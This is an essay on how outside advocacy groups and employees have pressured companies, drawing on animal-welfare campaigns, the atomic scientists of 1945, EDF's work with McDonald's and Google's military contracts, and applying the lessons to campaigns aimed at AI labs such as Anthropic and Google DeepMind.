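Animal welfare groups have a established method for this sort of campaign, and some people in AI safety want to copy it. A group picks a company and a specific demand, such as a promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. It first asks for a private meeting, where it argues that the change is right and would be good publicity. The meeting can be enough. By one person's recollection, the British branch of The Humane League won about 50 commitments in its first year with a single member of staff, mostly by asking. If the company refuses, the group turns to petitions, protests and bad publicity, and continues until agreeing looks less damaging than refusing. Full-time staff run the campaign, so the company can't wait for volunteers to lose interest.

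Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, which funded much of this work, counted about 3,000 new corporate policies in ten years. Of the companies whose deadline for going cage-free had passed, 88% had kept their promise. When PauseAI was new, advocates of this approach pointed out that AI safety had expert policy institutes and street protesters, but no groups in between that would meet a company, make a demand and then keep up the pressure.

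A campaigner who had just left The Humane League to explore campaigns against AI labs explained why they might fail. In the campaigner's experience, companies generally gave in if they expected the campaign to cost them at least as much as the change. Switching to cage-free eggs raises the price of one ingredient by a low double-digit percentage, and a food company can work out the total in advance. A lab that slows down can't put a limit on what it might lose. In December 2022 Google reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, even though it had more than 90% of the web search market. A campaign would have to threaten a lab with enormous losses to outweigh its fear of losing to a competitor.

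This seems right for demands to slow down, and it suggests that companies will do so only if a law or an agreement binds their competitors too. The objection is much weaker against demands that are easy to meet, such as publishing a policy or naming a contact for outside critics. Campaigners can also target the company with more to lose. A boycott of everything Microsoft sells might hurt it more than a boycott of ChatGPT would hurt OpenAI, since Microsoft has a much wider range of products. Discontent among staff who are hard to replace also matters more to a lab than to a supermarket. Greg Brockman held back his second $25 million for Leading the Future after employees objected, though this meant giving up a political donation rather than a product.

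The same campaigner worried that the demands were not precise enough. Food companies readily say they are "committed to animal welfare" because nobody can hold them to it. When animal groups wanted healthier breeds of chicken but did not yet know which were best, they got companies to promise to use whatever breeds a named certifier approved after further research. A lab could similarly promise to run and report whatever safety tests an agreed outside body chooses. Altman's September promise to evaluators gave no outside body that role.

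### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, has worked both with and against lab leaders. In May 2023 it published a statement on AI risk that Altman backed. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

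*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out three charges that CAIS made against Anthropic. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but presents it to investors as a core advantage. The second is that in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The first charge fairly describes a tension that Anthropic admits to, since Dario Amodei has called for the industry to slow down. Anyone can check the second, because it concerns a published policy. Anthropic would presumably answer that a cautious company at the front is better than a careless one, and it can point to the access it gave METR in October.

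The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called its signers "a rare coalition". They included Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The heads of PauseAI, The Midas Project and MIRI also signed. The wording helped people with opposing views sign the same statement. It accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist can read as a complaint about too much regulation and a safety campaigner can read as a complaint about too little.

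Frank (2026) reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed the statement by the evening of 19 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 five days later. They also reported that the share sale raised over $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, making it the largest stock market launch ever. The statement did not visibly deter investors.

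The statement mentions Anthropic's employees only as people whom the company courts with "safety branding". CAIS reached them through a website and the press, as it reached everyone else, and did not ask them to resign, raise anything with their managers or sign a separate letter. The website's form requires a full name and has no option to sign anonymously, which *Pacing the Frontier* had offered. An Anthropic researcher who wanted to sign would therefore have had to condemn their employer under their own name, in the week their shares went on the market.

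The 92 names on the website include a former OpenAI researcher, Gretchen Krueger, and a co-founder of xAI, Igor Babuschkin, but nobody who lists Anthropic as their current employer. Neither the company nor its staff seems to have responded publicly. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that when the researcher resigned in September, important members of staff who were staying publicly endorsed the view that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe. The lack of a public response therefore does not show that all of Anthropic's staff disagree with the campaign.

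The September warning was at least as frightening as the November one, but it came from a colleague and was about AI companies in general. CAIS singled out Anthropic and accused it of using safety as a sales pitch, which implied that its safety researchers' work was part of the advertising. Some of them may privately suspect this, but few people would say so just because a stranger had said it on a website. CAIS may have accepted losing their support because it was mainly trying to reach investors and the public.

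### Who gets corrected

Groups that keep their distance also miss out on information, as Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025). He uses "moderates" for people who try to persuade AI companies to make modest changes, and "radicals" for people who campaign for sweeping ones, such as a halt to development. Shlegeris spends much of his time talking to lab employees, who know a lot about AI and about their own companies. If he proposes a safety measure that could not work, they tell him why. Radicals speak mostly to politicians and the public, who seldom know enough to spot a mistake and whose attention is hard to get. Radicals can therefore go on being wrong, and may even do better with a simpler, less accurate claim.

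Shlegeris thought the effect was "pretty big". People who work on radical policy change often struck him as "disconnected from reality and sloppy with their thinking", and too ready to treat companies as faceless villains. He did not think this was strong evidence that moderates had chosen the better strategy, and he called radical activism very promising. He also admitted that he had mostly conflated being a moderate with working with people at AI companies, although someone can lobby a government for very small changes without ever meeting a researcher.

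One reader objected that a well-informed audience may still be the wrong one, and compared moderates to a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. Another thought that big changes inside companies depend much more on building alliances than on technical knowledge. A third suspected that alliances matter more only because people usually get the technical details right, and that getting them badly wrong would become a bigger obstacle.

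The most useful reply was that radicals can keep much of the benefit if they want it. Someone can donate to PauseAI or join a protest and still try to describe Anthropic's strategy in a way its defenders would accept, and worry about looking ill-informed to its thoughtful supporters. The PauseAI volunteer who described the DeepMind campaign agreed that radicals could keep some of the advantages, but was struggling to get the important one, "engaged two-way conversation with frontier lab folk", and called this a trade-off.

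That admission supports Shlegeris more than the rest of the exchange does. A radical can read everything a lab publishes and still not learn that the team responsible for a promised test has lost half its staff. But while employees will quickly tell an advocate that a proposed test is impractical, they are less likely to notice if the company should not be building the system at all, since anyone firmly convinced of that has probably left or never applied.

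### How friendship and money soften criticism

Shlegeris agreed that moderates can end up too friendly to AI companies. One reader thought this friendliness distorts judgement as much as ignorance does. The better people know and like someone, the harder it is for them to believe that the person's work is making the world worse. Seven of 17 experts interviewed about how industry influences AI policy mentioned the wish for status as one of the ways. An advocate who enjoys the respect of lab researchers risks losing it by calling their employer reckless.

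Money can have the same effect. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a group is captured once its funding damages its ability to reach conclusions that threaten the funder, even if it currently has no such conclusion to report. The post compares safety groups that depend on wealth from Anthropic to an institute that evaluates a drug company's products with the company's money. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but nobody can rely on the institute to report a drug's failure.

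Labs pay employees partly in shares, so an Anthropic researcher who helps a campaign against Anthropic is acting against their own financial interest. Such help is therefore unusually good evidence of sincerity. For the same reason, employees who stay silent may still agree with the campaign, and those who advise an advocacy group on its criticism of their company may not be neutral.

People disagree about how far capture has gone. *Have we already lost*, a discussion on LessWrong, included the claim that the AI safety community doesn't really exist independently of Anthropic. Other participants called this an exaggeration and said it was false of work on policy and public opinion. The November statement supports them, since the leaders of many safety groups signed it. But the displayed names include nobody from Encode, METR or Apollo Research, which all have relationships with labs to protect.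 Their absence could be a sign of capture, or it could be ordinary prudence, since an evaluator that signed would find it hard to present its next report on Anthropic as impartial.

### Whose money to accept

Campaign groups have tried to deal with this through rules about donations. Humans in Control (HIC), for example, accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but not from their founders or top executives. HIC recruits volunteers across the United States and wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over in August. HIC ultimately wants an international agreement not to build AI that people can't control, a goal every lab would have reservations about.

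HIC probably makes this distinction because founders and executives decide what the company does and speak for it. A gift from one of them could be an attempt to buy goodwill, and would look like one even if it weren't. An ordinary researcher can't promise HIC anything on the company's behalf. Refusing researchers' money too would turn away people who agree with the campaign and may want a low-risk way to help. Encode's *Donate* page sets out a similar rule and says that rank-and-file employees of every frontier AI company have given money.

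HIC's rule depends on job titles, which are a poor guide to wealth. Suppose a newly hired finance chief offers $1,000 and a research engineer who joined the same lab early offers $200,000. HIC would refuse the first gift and could accept the second, although the engineer may own far more of the company. An OpenAI research engineer did give $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance. A small group with such a donor would depend on one person's continued approval, and perhaps on the price of one lab's shares.

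HIC could deal with this by limiting how much of its budget comes from any one lab's staff and by selling donated shares immediately. Under rules drafted for its anonymous donors, PauseAI instead asks about any large financial interest in AI but usually accepts the gift. It returns the money if the donor then tries to influence strategy, for example by steering protests towards Anthropic and away from OpenAI. This relies heavily on the board's willingness to return money it may already have budgeted.

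Warnow signed the statement against Anthropic, so employees' donations had not stopped HIC's leader from criticising a lab. This is only weak evidence that the rule works, because it isn't clear how much Anthropic's staff had given, if anything. Funding can also push groups towards confrontation. The Future of Life Institute, whose chair and chief executive both signed the statement, helps to fund Encode.

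Donors need some protection too. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for information on all its funding sources, and a similar demand could expose employees who had given quietly. A group could publish the total it receives from each lab's staff without naming donors. OpenAI has said that its employees may donate to political organisations and advise them in a personal capacity, but an employee might reasonably hesitate to rely on this when advising a group campaigning against OpenAI.

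### Does outside pressure help the people inside?

Many scholars of social movements think radicals can help moderates. A company facing protesters may find a polite group with a smaller demand more attractive, and the public may come to see that group as reasonable. The PauseAI volunteer called this a "pincer movement". On this view, the protesters outside Anthropic made Encode's job easier, whether or not either group intended it.

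Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks the AI safety community's best assets are its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both, Transformer reports. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that arguments about safety will never outweigh the industry's money unless the movement joins forces with larger groups, such as workers and parents. Leicht and McCoy are mostly arguing about Congress. Credibility probably matters more inside a lab than in Congress, because a researcher who repeats an outsider's exaggeration to colleagues will look foolish.

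CAIS has had trouble keeping both audiences happy. In 2025 it hired John Sherman, a podcast host, to lead its public engagement. They parted ways a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. His name now appears on the website of CAIS's statement against Anthropic, where Anthropic employees deciding whether to trust the organisers can see it.

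There is very little evidence from AI on which effect is stronger. The strongest evidence that outside pressure helps comes from OpenAI's political spending, where journalists and advocacy groups told employees about activities that the employees then objected to. But the outsiders helped mainly by supplying facts, and protests played no obvious part. The strongest evidence that it does harm comes from the threats against OpenAI, which made any activist who approached the company look more dangerous, though no one has shown that the threats stopped any employee from talking to a moderate group. There are only a few frontier labs, and all of them have faced criticism from several directions at once, so there is no uncriticized lab to compare them with. An advocacy group could ask its contacts how willing they were to talk before and after a protest or a hostile statement, but no group seems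 to have published such a comparison.

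## Earlier campaigns that worked through insiders

Most campaigns aimed at frontier labs are too recent for anyone to know which of their gains will last, but some older campaigns have had longer to succeed or fail. In 1945, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the atomic bomb, tried to limit the bomb's use and then to shape the law that governed it. In 1990 and 1991, an environmental group worked with McDonald's to reduce the company's waste. In 2018, Google employees got their company to give up a military contract, although it signed a much broader one eight years later.

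### Szilard's petition

The physicist Leo Szilard had about as much standing as a scientist could have. He had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had written the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein encouraged the US government to start work on a bomb, and was chief physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory. He had wanted the United States to have a bomb before Nazi Germany did, but in spring 1945 he took a memorandum arguing against its use to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Byrnes refused to show it to President Truman. In June, Szilard and several Chicago colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb to Japan first. Four prominent scientists who advised the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, rejected the idea.

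Szilard then wrote a petition and softened it over several drafts. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), no longer opposed every use of the bomb. Szilard asked Truman not to use it unless the United States had published its peace terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. In that case, he asked Truman to decide for himself after weighing the moral responsibilities. Seventy people in Chicago signed this version, including Szilard, and at least 20 of them were junior scientists or research assistants.

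General Leslie Groves, the project's military commander, insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to the physicist Arthur Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, then sent it to Secretary of War Henry Stimson. According to the museum, Stimson was in Europe with Truman, so an assistant filed the petition as "Secret" and neither man ever saw it. Groves thought this kind of meddling endangered the whole project, and the official route let him stop the petition without answering it.

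He could also limit who signed. Most people on the project did not know they were building a bomb, so they could not object to it. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where many scientists were willing to sign, military authorities halted the petition because it implied that a usable weapon existed. Edward Teller planned to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it by arguing that scientists should not apply political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened.

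The signers took a risk. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* reproduces a letter in which Groves asked Winston Churchill's science adviser about an earlier meeting with Szilard. If Szilard had revealed secrets there, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act, but he found nothing he could use. Officials also drew up lists that marked each signer "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when the person had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online with details from the lists, thinks officials meant to use the lists for retaliation. This is a reasonable inference, but still an inference. The museum says few signers kept working on weapons after the war. Many could not get security clearance, but others no longer wanted such work.

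Laboratory managers had a safer way to learn what scientists thought. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, told Compton that each person had put the number of a preferred option in an envelope, without having to give a name. But the results of a private poll stay with the people who commissioned it. Szilard also wanted every member of each group to have the chance to "go on record", as he wrote in *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. The petition achieved that, though the public learned of it too late to affect the decision.

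Leo Szilard's petition might have failed even if Truman had read it. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos who liked the idea, felt that the military had long since decided to use the bomb.

### What changed after Hiroshima

For two months after the bombings, the scientists' new associations said little in public because the War Department had asked them to show restraint. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) dates the end of this restraint to 3 October 1945, when the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped to draft, appeared. The bill would have created an atomic energy commission with sole custody of materials, plants and technical information. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, military officers could in some circumstances have filled the commission's two top full-time posts, and researchers who shared atomic information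 could have faced large fines or years in prison.

The House committee planned a single day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard from Groves and others close to the War Department. The scientists with the best access to government did not oppose the bill. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Oppenheimer all thought it acceptable, although Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Many of their colleagues at Chicago and Oak Ridge disagreed and flooded the committee with protests. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. The committee added a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified.

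By the end of October, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had come to Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists. It had only a small office and one secretary, but the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large federation of labour unions, joined it in supporting civilian control. The Chicago scientists also got legal help from Edward Levi, a law professor, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

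Truman withdrew his support for the bill after one of his officials, John Snyder, listed its faults. Senator Brien McMahon then took up the issue as chair of a new Senate committee, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser, and the senators spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics. McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December. The original version represented the views of the project's scientists, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The scientists later had to compromise. The Senate added a committee through which the armed forces could advise, and the final text let the president order the delivery of weapons to the military. But the Atomic Energy Act that Truman signed on 1 August 1946 still put five civilians in charge, which Groves had opposed.

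Szilard took part in both efforts, so his personal standing can't explain why one failed and the other succeeded. The second campaign didn't have more senior people behind it either. Drueding describes its members as mostly young, working scientists, and only six of the 23 delegates at the Federation's Washington office in November 1945 were 35 or older. The laboratory leaders who already advised the government stayed out.

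The end of secrecy mattered most. In July the scientists could not tell the public what they were worried about, but by October the public had heard of the bomb and wanted to hear from the people who had built it. The scientists also had more people to approach. Szilard's petition was for one man, and anyone who handled it along the way could stop it, whereas a bill in Congress could be taken to hundreds of people, and McMahon needed the scientists' expertise to write a better one. Finally, many other Americans, including unions and women's clubs, wanted civilian control, which also protected the scientists' own freedom to do research and publish it.

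Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) offers a different explanation for the turn to the public. Oppenheimer met Truman privately and told him that scientists felt they had blood on their hands. Truman was disgusted, and later called him a "cry-baby scientist". In the magazine's account, the failed meeting led the scientists to appeal directly to the public, and in February 1946 William Higinbotham, the Federation's chairman, asked the advertising industry for help. The meeting can't have started the public campaign, because Truman placed the meeting five or six months before May 1946 and the scientists had been protesting openly since early October 1945. But it may well have encouraged them to use advertising.

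### What the scientists kept

The scientists failed to win international control of atomic energy, which Drueding says was what they wanted most. Negotiations at the United Nations ended in deadlock after a few years. At home, Cold War politics turned against them. From 1947, scientists who had been active in the movement found it harder to get security clearances. A congressional committee pursued Condon for years over alleged ties to spies, and he never fully escaped suspicion, though nobody found him guilty. Members of the movement began telling each other to separate scientific facts from political opinions. By 1950, Drueding writes, financial and political troubles had more or less shut the movement down.

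The decline may have been less complete than that. A 1949 Federation of American Scientists newsletter mentions at least seven chapters that met to organise letter-writing campaigns, and quotes a Washington newspaper comparing the telegrams to those sent during the fight over military control. The Federation still exists. But the Act was more durable than the movement because it did not depend on its supporters keeping their security clearances.

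This history supports the idea that lab employees can help most when legislators are considering a bill and need someone to explain the technology, as they did over California's AI bills. It also gives some reason to look beyond the famous advisers, who may have access because they rarely oppose the people who grant it. The analogy has serious limits, though. The atomic scientists worked on one government project, which Congress could transfer to civilian control by passing a law, while AI labs are private companies in several countries. In 1945 nobody needed persuading that the bomb worked, but people still dispute the worst dangers of AI. The scientists also stood to gain professionally from civilian control, whereas many lab employees own shares that could lose value if the law slowed their company down.

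### The Environmental Defense Fund at McDonald's

By the late 1980s, McDonald's foam "clamshell" boxes had become a symbol of waste, and grassroots groups were campaigning against the company under the name McToxics. The company's general counsel, Shelby Yastrow, came to believe it would have to give in to public opinion. According to EBSCO's *McToxics Campaign Begins*, Yastrow and Fred Krupp, the head of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), were both due to appear on a television programme, and Yastrow used the occasion to start talking to Krupp. On 1 August 1990 the company and EDF agreed to set up a joint task force on solid waste.

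EDF had the kind of access that Encode has never had at a lab. Its staff sat with McDonald's executives and a representative of the business that bought the company's packaging, and they worked together for six months under a written agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages* gives several of the terms:

- McDonald's would not pay EDF.
- McDonald's could not use EDF's name in promotion.
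- McDonald's did not have to take the task force's advice.
- Neither side had committed itself to a joint report.

EDF could publish its own conclusions if it and McDonald's disagreed. Each party also paid its own expenses, according to McSpotlight's *Day 008* (1994), a court transcript in which a former task force member testified that EDF took no corporate money. EDF could therefore leave the task force without losing income. McDonald's was also careful about its own independence. Yastrow stressed that the task force would not be running the company, the Los Angeles Times reported.

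McDonald's acted quickly, announcing in November 1990 that it would phase out foam clamshells. The task force had originally planned only to recommend options, but by April 1991 it had produced a waste reduction policy and a detailed plan that were already in effect, according to McSpotlight. The Environmental Defense Fund says that over the first decade the company switched to paper wraps and light recycled boxes, replaced bleached carry-out bags with unbleached ones, and made dozens of less visible changes behind the counter. The two were still working together in 2010, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2010). Both Environmental Defense Fund accounts are joint celebrations of an anniversary, so they are hardly impartial, but customers could see that the foam box was gone.

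It is harder to say how much of this was due to EDF. The task force member, who by 1994 worked for McDonald's, testified that the company had already been trying to reduce its waste, as McSpotlight also records. He had an obvious interest in saying so. The grassroots campaigners could fairly reply that Yastrow would not have been looking for an environmental group to talk to if they had left the company alone. Their pressure probably better explains why McDonald's acted at all, though EDF may have had more influence on what it did. McDonald's had been experimenting with recycling foam, and a polystyrene recycling company was disappointed when it stopped. EDF had long favoured paper and cardboard. Without EDF's involvement, McDonald's might have responded to the campaign by keeping its foam boxes and recycling them.

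This is a better example of outside pressure helping moderates than any yet from AI. The grassroots groups made it unpleasant for the company to keep its existing practices, and EDF offered it a respectable way to change them. There is no sign that EDF and the grassroots groups planned this together.

McDonald's benefited from EDF's reputation despite the terms EDF had set. The 1994 testimony comes from a libel case that McDonald's had brought against two British activists who had criticised it, partly over the environment. The company's barrister took the witness through the task force's report, including the provisions that protected EDF's independence. Although McDonald's had agreed not to use EDF's name in promotion, it used their joint work to defend itself against other campaigners. A safety group negotiating with a lab should expect the lab to use their work in the same way. The group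 could ask the lab to agree not to cite the partnership in lobbying or litigation, though the lab might refuse.

Most of the agreement would transfer well to AI. An advocacy group could refuse a lab's money, cover its own costs and keep the right to publish alone, without accepting the redactions that evaluators accept in return for seeing unreleased models. But packaging was a much easier subject, because nobody needed confidential information to judge a paper wrapper and customers could check the result themselves. A similar task force might help a lab improve its whistleblowing policy or incident reports, but like any campaign to slow a lab down, it would run into the lab's fear of losing to a competitor.

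### Google and Project Maven

A more recent campaign opposed Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. It took place inside Google, which now owns a frontier lab, and the employees needed no outside group to give them access. In 2018 they wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*, they asked him to cancel the project and to draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

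The number of signatures grew from about 3,100 to nearly 4,000. About a dozen people resigned, and Gizmodo's *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract* (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One employee who resigned said management had been listening to people's concerns less and less over the preceding months. Outsiders also backed the employees. In *An open letter to tell Google* (2018), the sociologist Antonio Casilli describes joining a letter of support that more than a thousand researchers eventually signed.

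Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, attributes the decision to the protest, and no other explanation fits the timing as well. A few days later, Google published a set of AI principles, which it called "concrete standards". The employees had won a good deal, but less than they had asked for, and Google has since taken back most of it:

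| What employees asked for | What Google did in 2018 | Where things stood in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel Project Maven | Let the contract run out in 2019 | A new, classified agreement with the Pentagon |
| Never build warfare technology | Ruled out AI whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that breaks international norms | Both pledges gone since February 2025 |
| Publicise the policy | Published it | Published a revised version |
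| Enforce it | Named no outside enforcer | None named |

The 2018 pledge was weaker than it looked. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. Injuring people is not obviously the principal purpose of software that picks out objects in drone footage, so the pledge might have allowed another project like Maven. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported at the time that Pichai had not explained how anyone would hold the company to it.

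Google dropped the pledge on 4 February 2025. In *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Bloomberg's Love, Solon and Alba (2025) compared the new page with screenshots of the old one and found that Google had removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. According to Fortune (2025), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. That is a serious argument, and Google was entitled to change its mind. But the employees had won a promise that the company could withdraw without anyone's agreement.

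### The same fight in 2026

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but experts said it does not oblige the Pentagon to respect those limits. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and a DeepMind researcher later put the total at about a thousand. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gathers several explanations for why protest worked in 2018 but not in 2026.

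Layoffs had made Google employees less willing to risk their jobs, and managers thought AI might soon replace some engineers anyway. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that Google had learned from that campaign and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Many staff did not know about the 2026 deal because the company had never announced it to them, which made it harder for a petition to gain support.

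Refusing had also become riskier. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, but Anthropic had not. The Pentagon responded by calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and telling military contractors to stop using its products. Google had no reason to expect such a response when it gave up Maven in 2018. The protesters in 2026 therefore had less bargaining power and were asking the company to risk more.

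Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, did not think Google would care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but thought it might care about ten who were hard to replace, or even one (*Why I left Google DeepMind*, 2026). He therefore focused on someone hard to replace, a strategy John Wentworth had recommended to safety advocates, and he had the advantage of already working there. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had spoken out against mass surveillance and had signed a personal pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner had lunch with Dean, collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a private petition to him in a day or two, and persuaded him to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic.

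None of this stopped the deal. Turner had wanted Dean to threaten to leave. Because the contract contained no binding concessions, Turner guesses that Dean never did, though Turner wasn't in the room. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Dean left in August to found a start-up with three colleagues, but there is no public evidence that he left because of the Pentagon deal. A campaign that depends on one powerful person has no other leverage if that person agrees with its aims but won't risk a job for them.

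Turner also tried official channels. He sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal he had written, with contract terms and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered the Pentagon instead. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who had junior colleagues look at it and then never replied. A few weeks later, Turner learned from a group chat that Google had signed the deal.

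Turner also failed to find allies like those the atomic scientists found in 1945. By his account, Yoshua Bengio's office declined to make a statement. Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, agreed at a conference to seek one from the ethics association he chairs, but it never appeared. Turner may be underestimating how hard it is for an association to agree on a position within days. Still, the 2018 protesters had the support of over a thousand outside researchers, while Turner relied mainly on a few well-known individuals, each of whom could decline to get involved.

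Turner resigned in June. Others, including the research engineer Sofia Liguori, have also said publicly that they left over the deal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported Liguori's departure in October. Google has not reversed its decision. Turner now wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation, because he no longer thinks society can rely on principled people standing firm.

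DeepMind's history suggests that a contract is not always enough. Hassabis has said that when its founders sold the company to Google in 2014, the agreement barred the use of its technology for military or intelligence purposes. It is unclear what became of that term. The founders had the best claim to enforce it, but they had sold the company, and Hassabis now worked for Google. A safety group that wins a written commitment from a lab should try to ensure that someone outside the lab can enforce it.

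## What studies of lobbying measure about personal connections

Alex Turner's attempt to stop Google's Pentagon deal depended heavily on one well-placed colleague, and an advocacy group's access to a lab can depend just as heavily on one member of its own staff. Nobody seems to have measured what a relationship with a lab employee is worth. The closest evidence is about US lobbyists, who must disclose their clients, fees and the issues they work on. Economists have used these records to study whether clients pay lobbyists for their expertise or their connections.

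### When a senator leaves office

Many lobbyists used to work for members of Congress, so they have both expertise and friends in office. High fees alone can't show which of the two their clients are paying for. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated them by looking at what happened to former Senate aides when the senator they had worked for left office. The aides lost a connection in the Senate but still had the same expertise.

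Former aides who became lobbyists brought in an average of 24% less revenue after the politician they had worked for left office. *Why Lobbyists Get Paid* (Conversable Economist, 2012) quotes the paper's estimate that this came to about $182,000 a year per lobbyist, and its finding that the former aides were then less likely to stay in lobbying. *“Revolving Door” Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010), a column about an earlier draft of the paper, put the loss at just over 20%, or $177,000, and reported that it lasted at least three years. Lobbyists lost more when the politician was more senior.

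The timing makes this convincing, because the lobbyist's revenue dropped when the senator left. If the lobbyist had already been losing clients as the senator's influence faded, revenue would have declined gradually.

The 24% figure is the share of revenue lobbyists lost when a senator they were connected to left office. The equivalent in lab engagement is a researcher quitting a lab, not a staff member quitting Encode. The lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, so most of what clients were paying for did not depend on that one senator.

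*Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) comes closer to measuring what one connected person is worth to an organisation. It examines former congressional officials who joined lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists, in jobs that could involve lobbying. The firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10–20%, but the increase reflects the new employees' knowledge and reputation as well as their contacts. A firm may also lose less than this when such a person leaves, because other staff may have met the contacts by then.

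### Do lobbyists follow people or issues?

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used records of about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008 to examine whether lobbyists sell their knowledge of an issue or their access to legislators. If a legislator moves from a health committee to a defence committee, a lobbyist who sells expertise in health care should keep working on health care, while one who sells access to that legislator should start working on defence.

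Many lobbyists followed the legislators they were connected to when those legislators took on new issues. A connected lobbyist's overlap with the new issues was 17% to 77% higher than average, depending on what the researchers controlled for. Lobbyists followed only legislators from their own party, and generalists did so more than specialists.

Expertise also mattered. Legislators mostly dealt with lobbyists from their own party, but about 26% of the specialists connected to a typical legislator came from the other party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists. Clients paid 3–5% more for work that involved a relevant specialist and 8–10% more for work that involved someone with a relevant connection. Specialists did not earn more when Congress became busy with their issue, because generalists took on the extra work. Bertrand and colleagues concluded that expertise and connections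 both matter but that connections are scarcer.

They used a rough measure of connection, counting a lobbyist and a legislator as connected if the lobbyist had donated to the legislator's campaign. They checked it against 127 lobbyists who had relatives in Congress and found that only 39% had donated to the relative, so the measure misses many close ties.

They also ran one of their tests on the former aides and bosses from the 2012 study. The aides were no more likely than other lobbyists to work on their old boss's issues. One explanation they offered was that some of these connections had lapsed. That is hard to reconcile with the 24% loss of revenue, unless the aides were approaching their old bosses about matters outside the bosses' committees. Either way, the result is a reason not to count every former colleague of an advocate as a current contact.

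Most of these studies concern ties to politicians, but congressional staff matter too. McCrain estimated in *Cashing In On Connections* that former staffers can earn hundreds of thousands of dollars more as lobbyists, depending on whom they know. This somewhat supports Thomas Larsen's view that advocates should not talk only to the people at the top.

### Getting a meeting with someone senior

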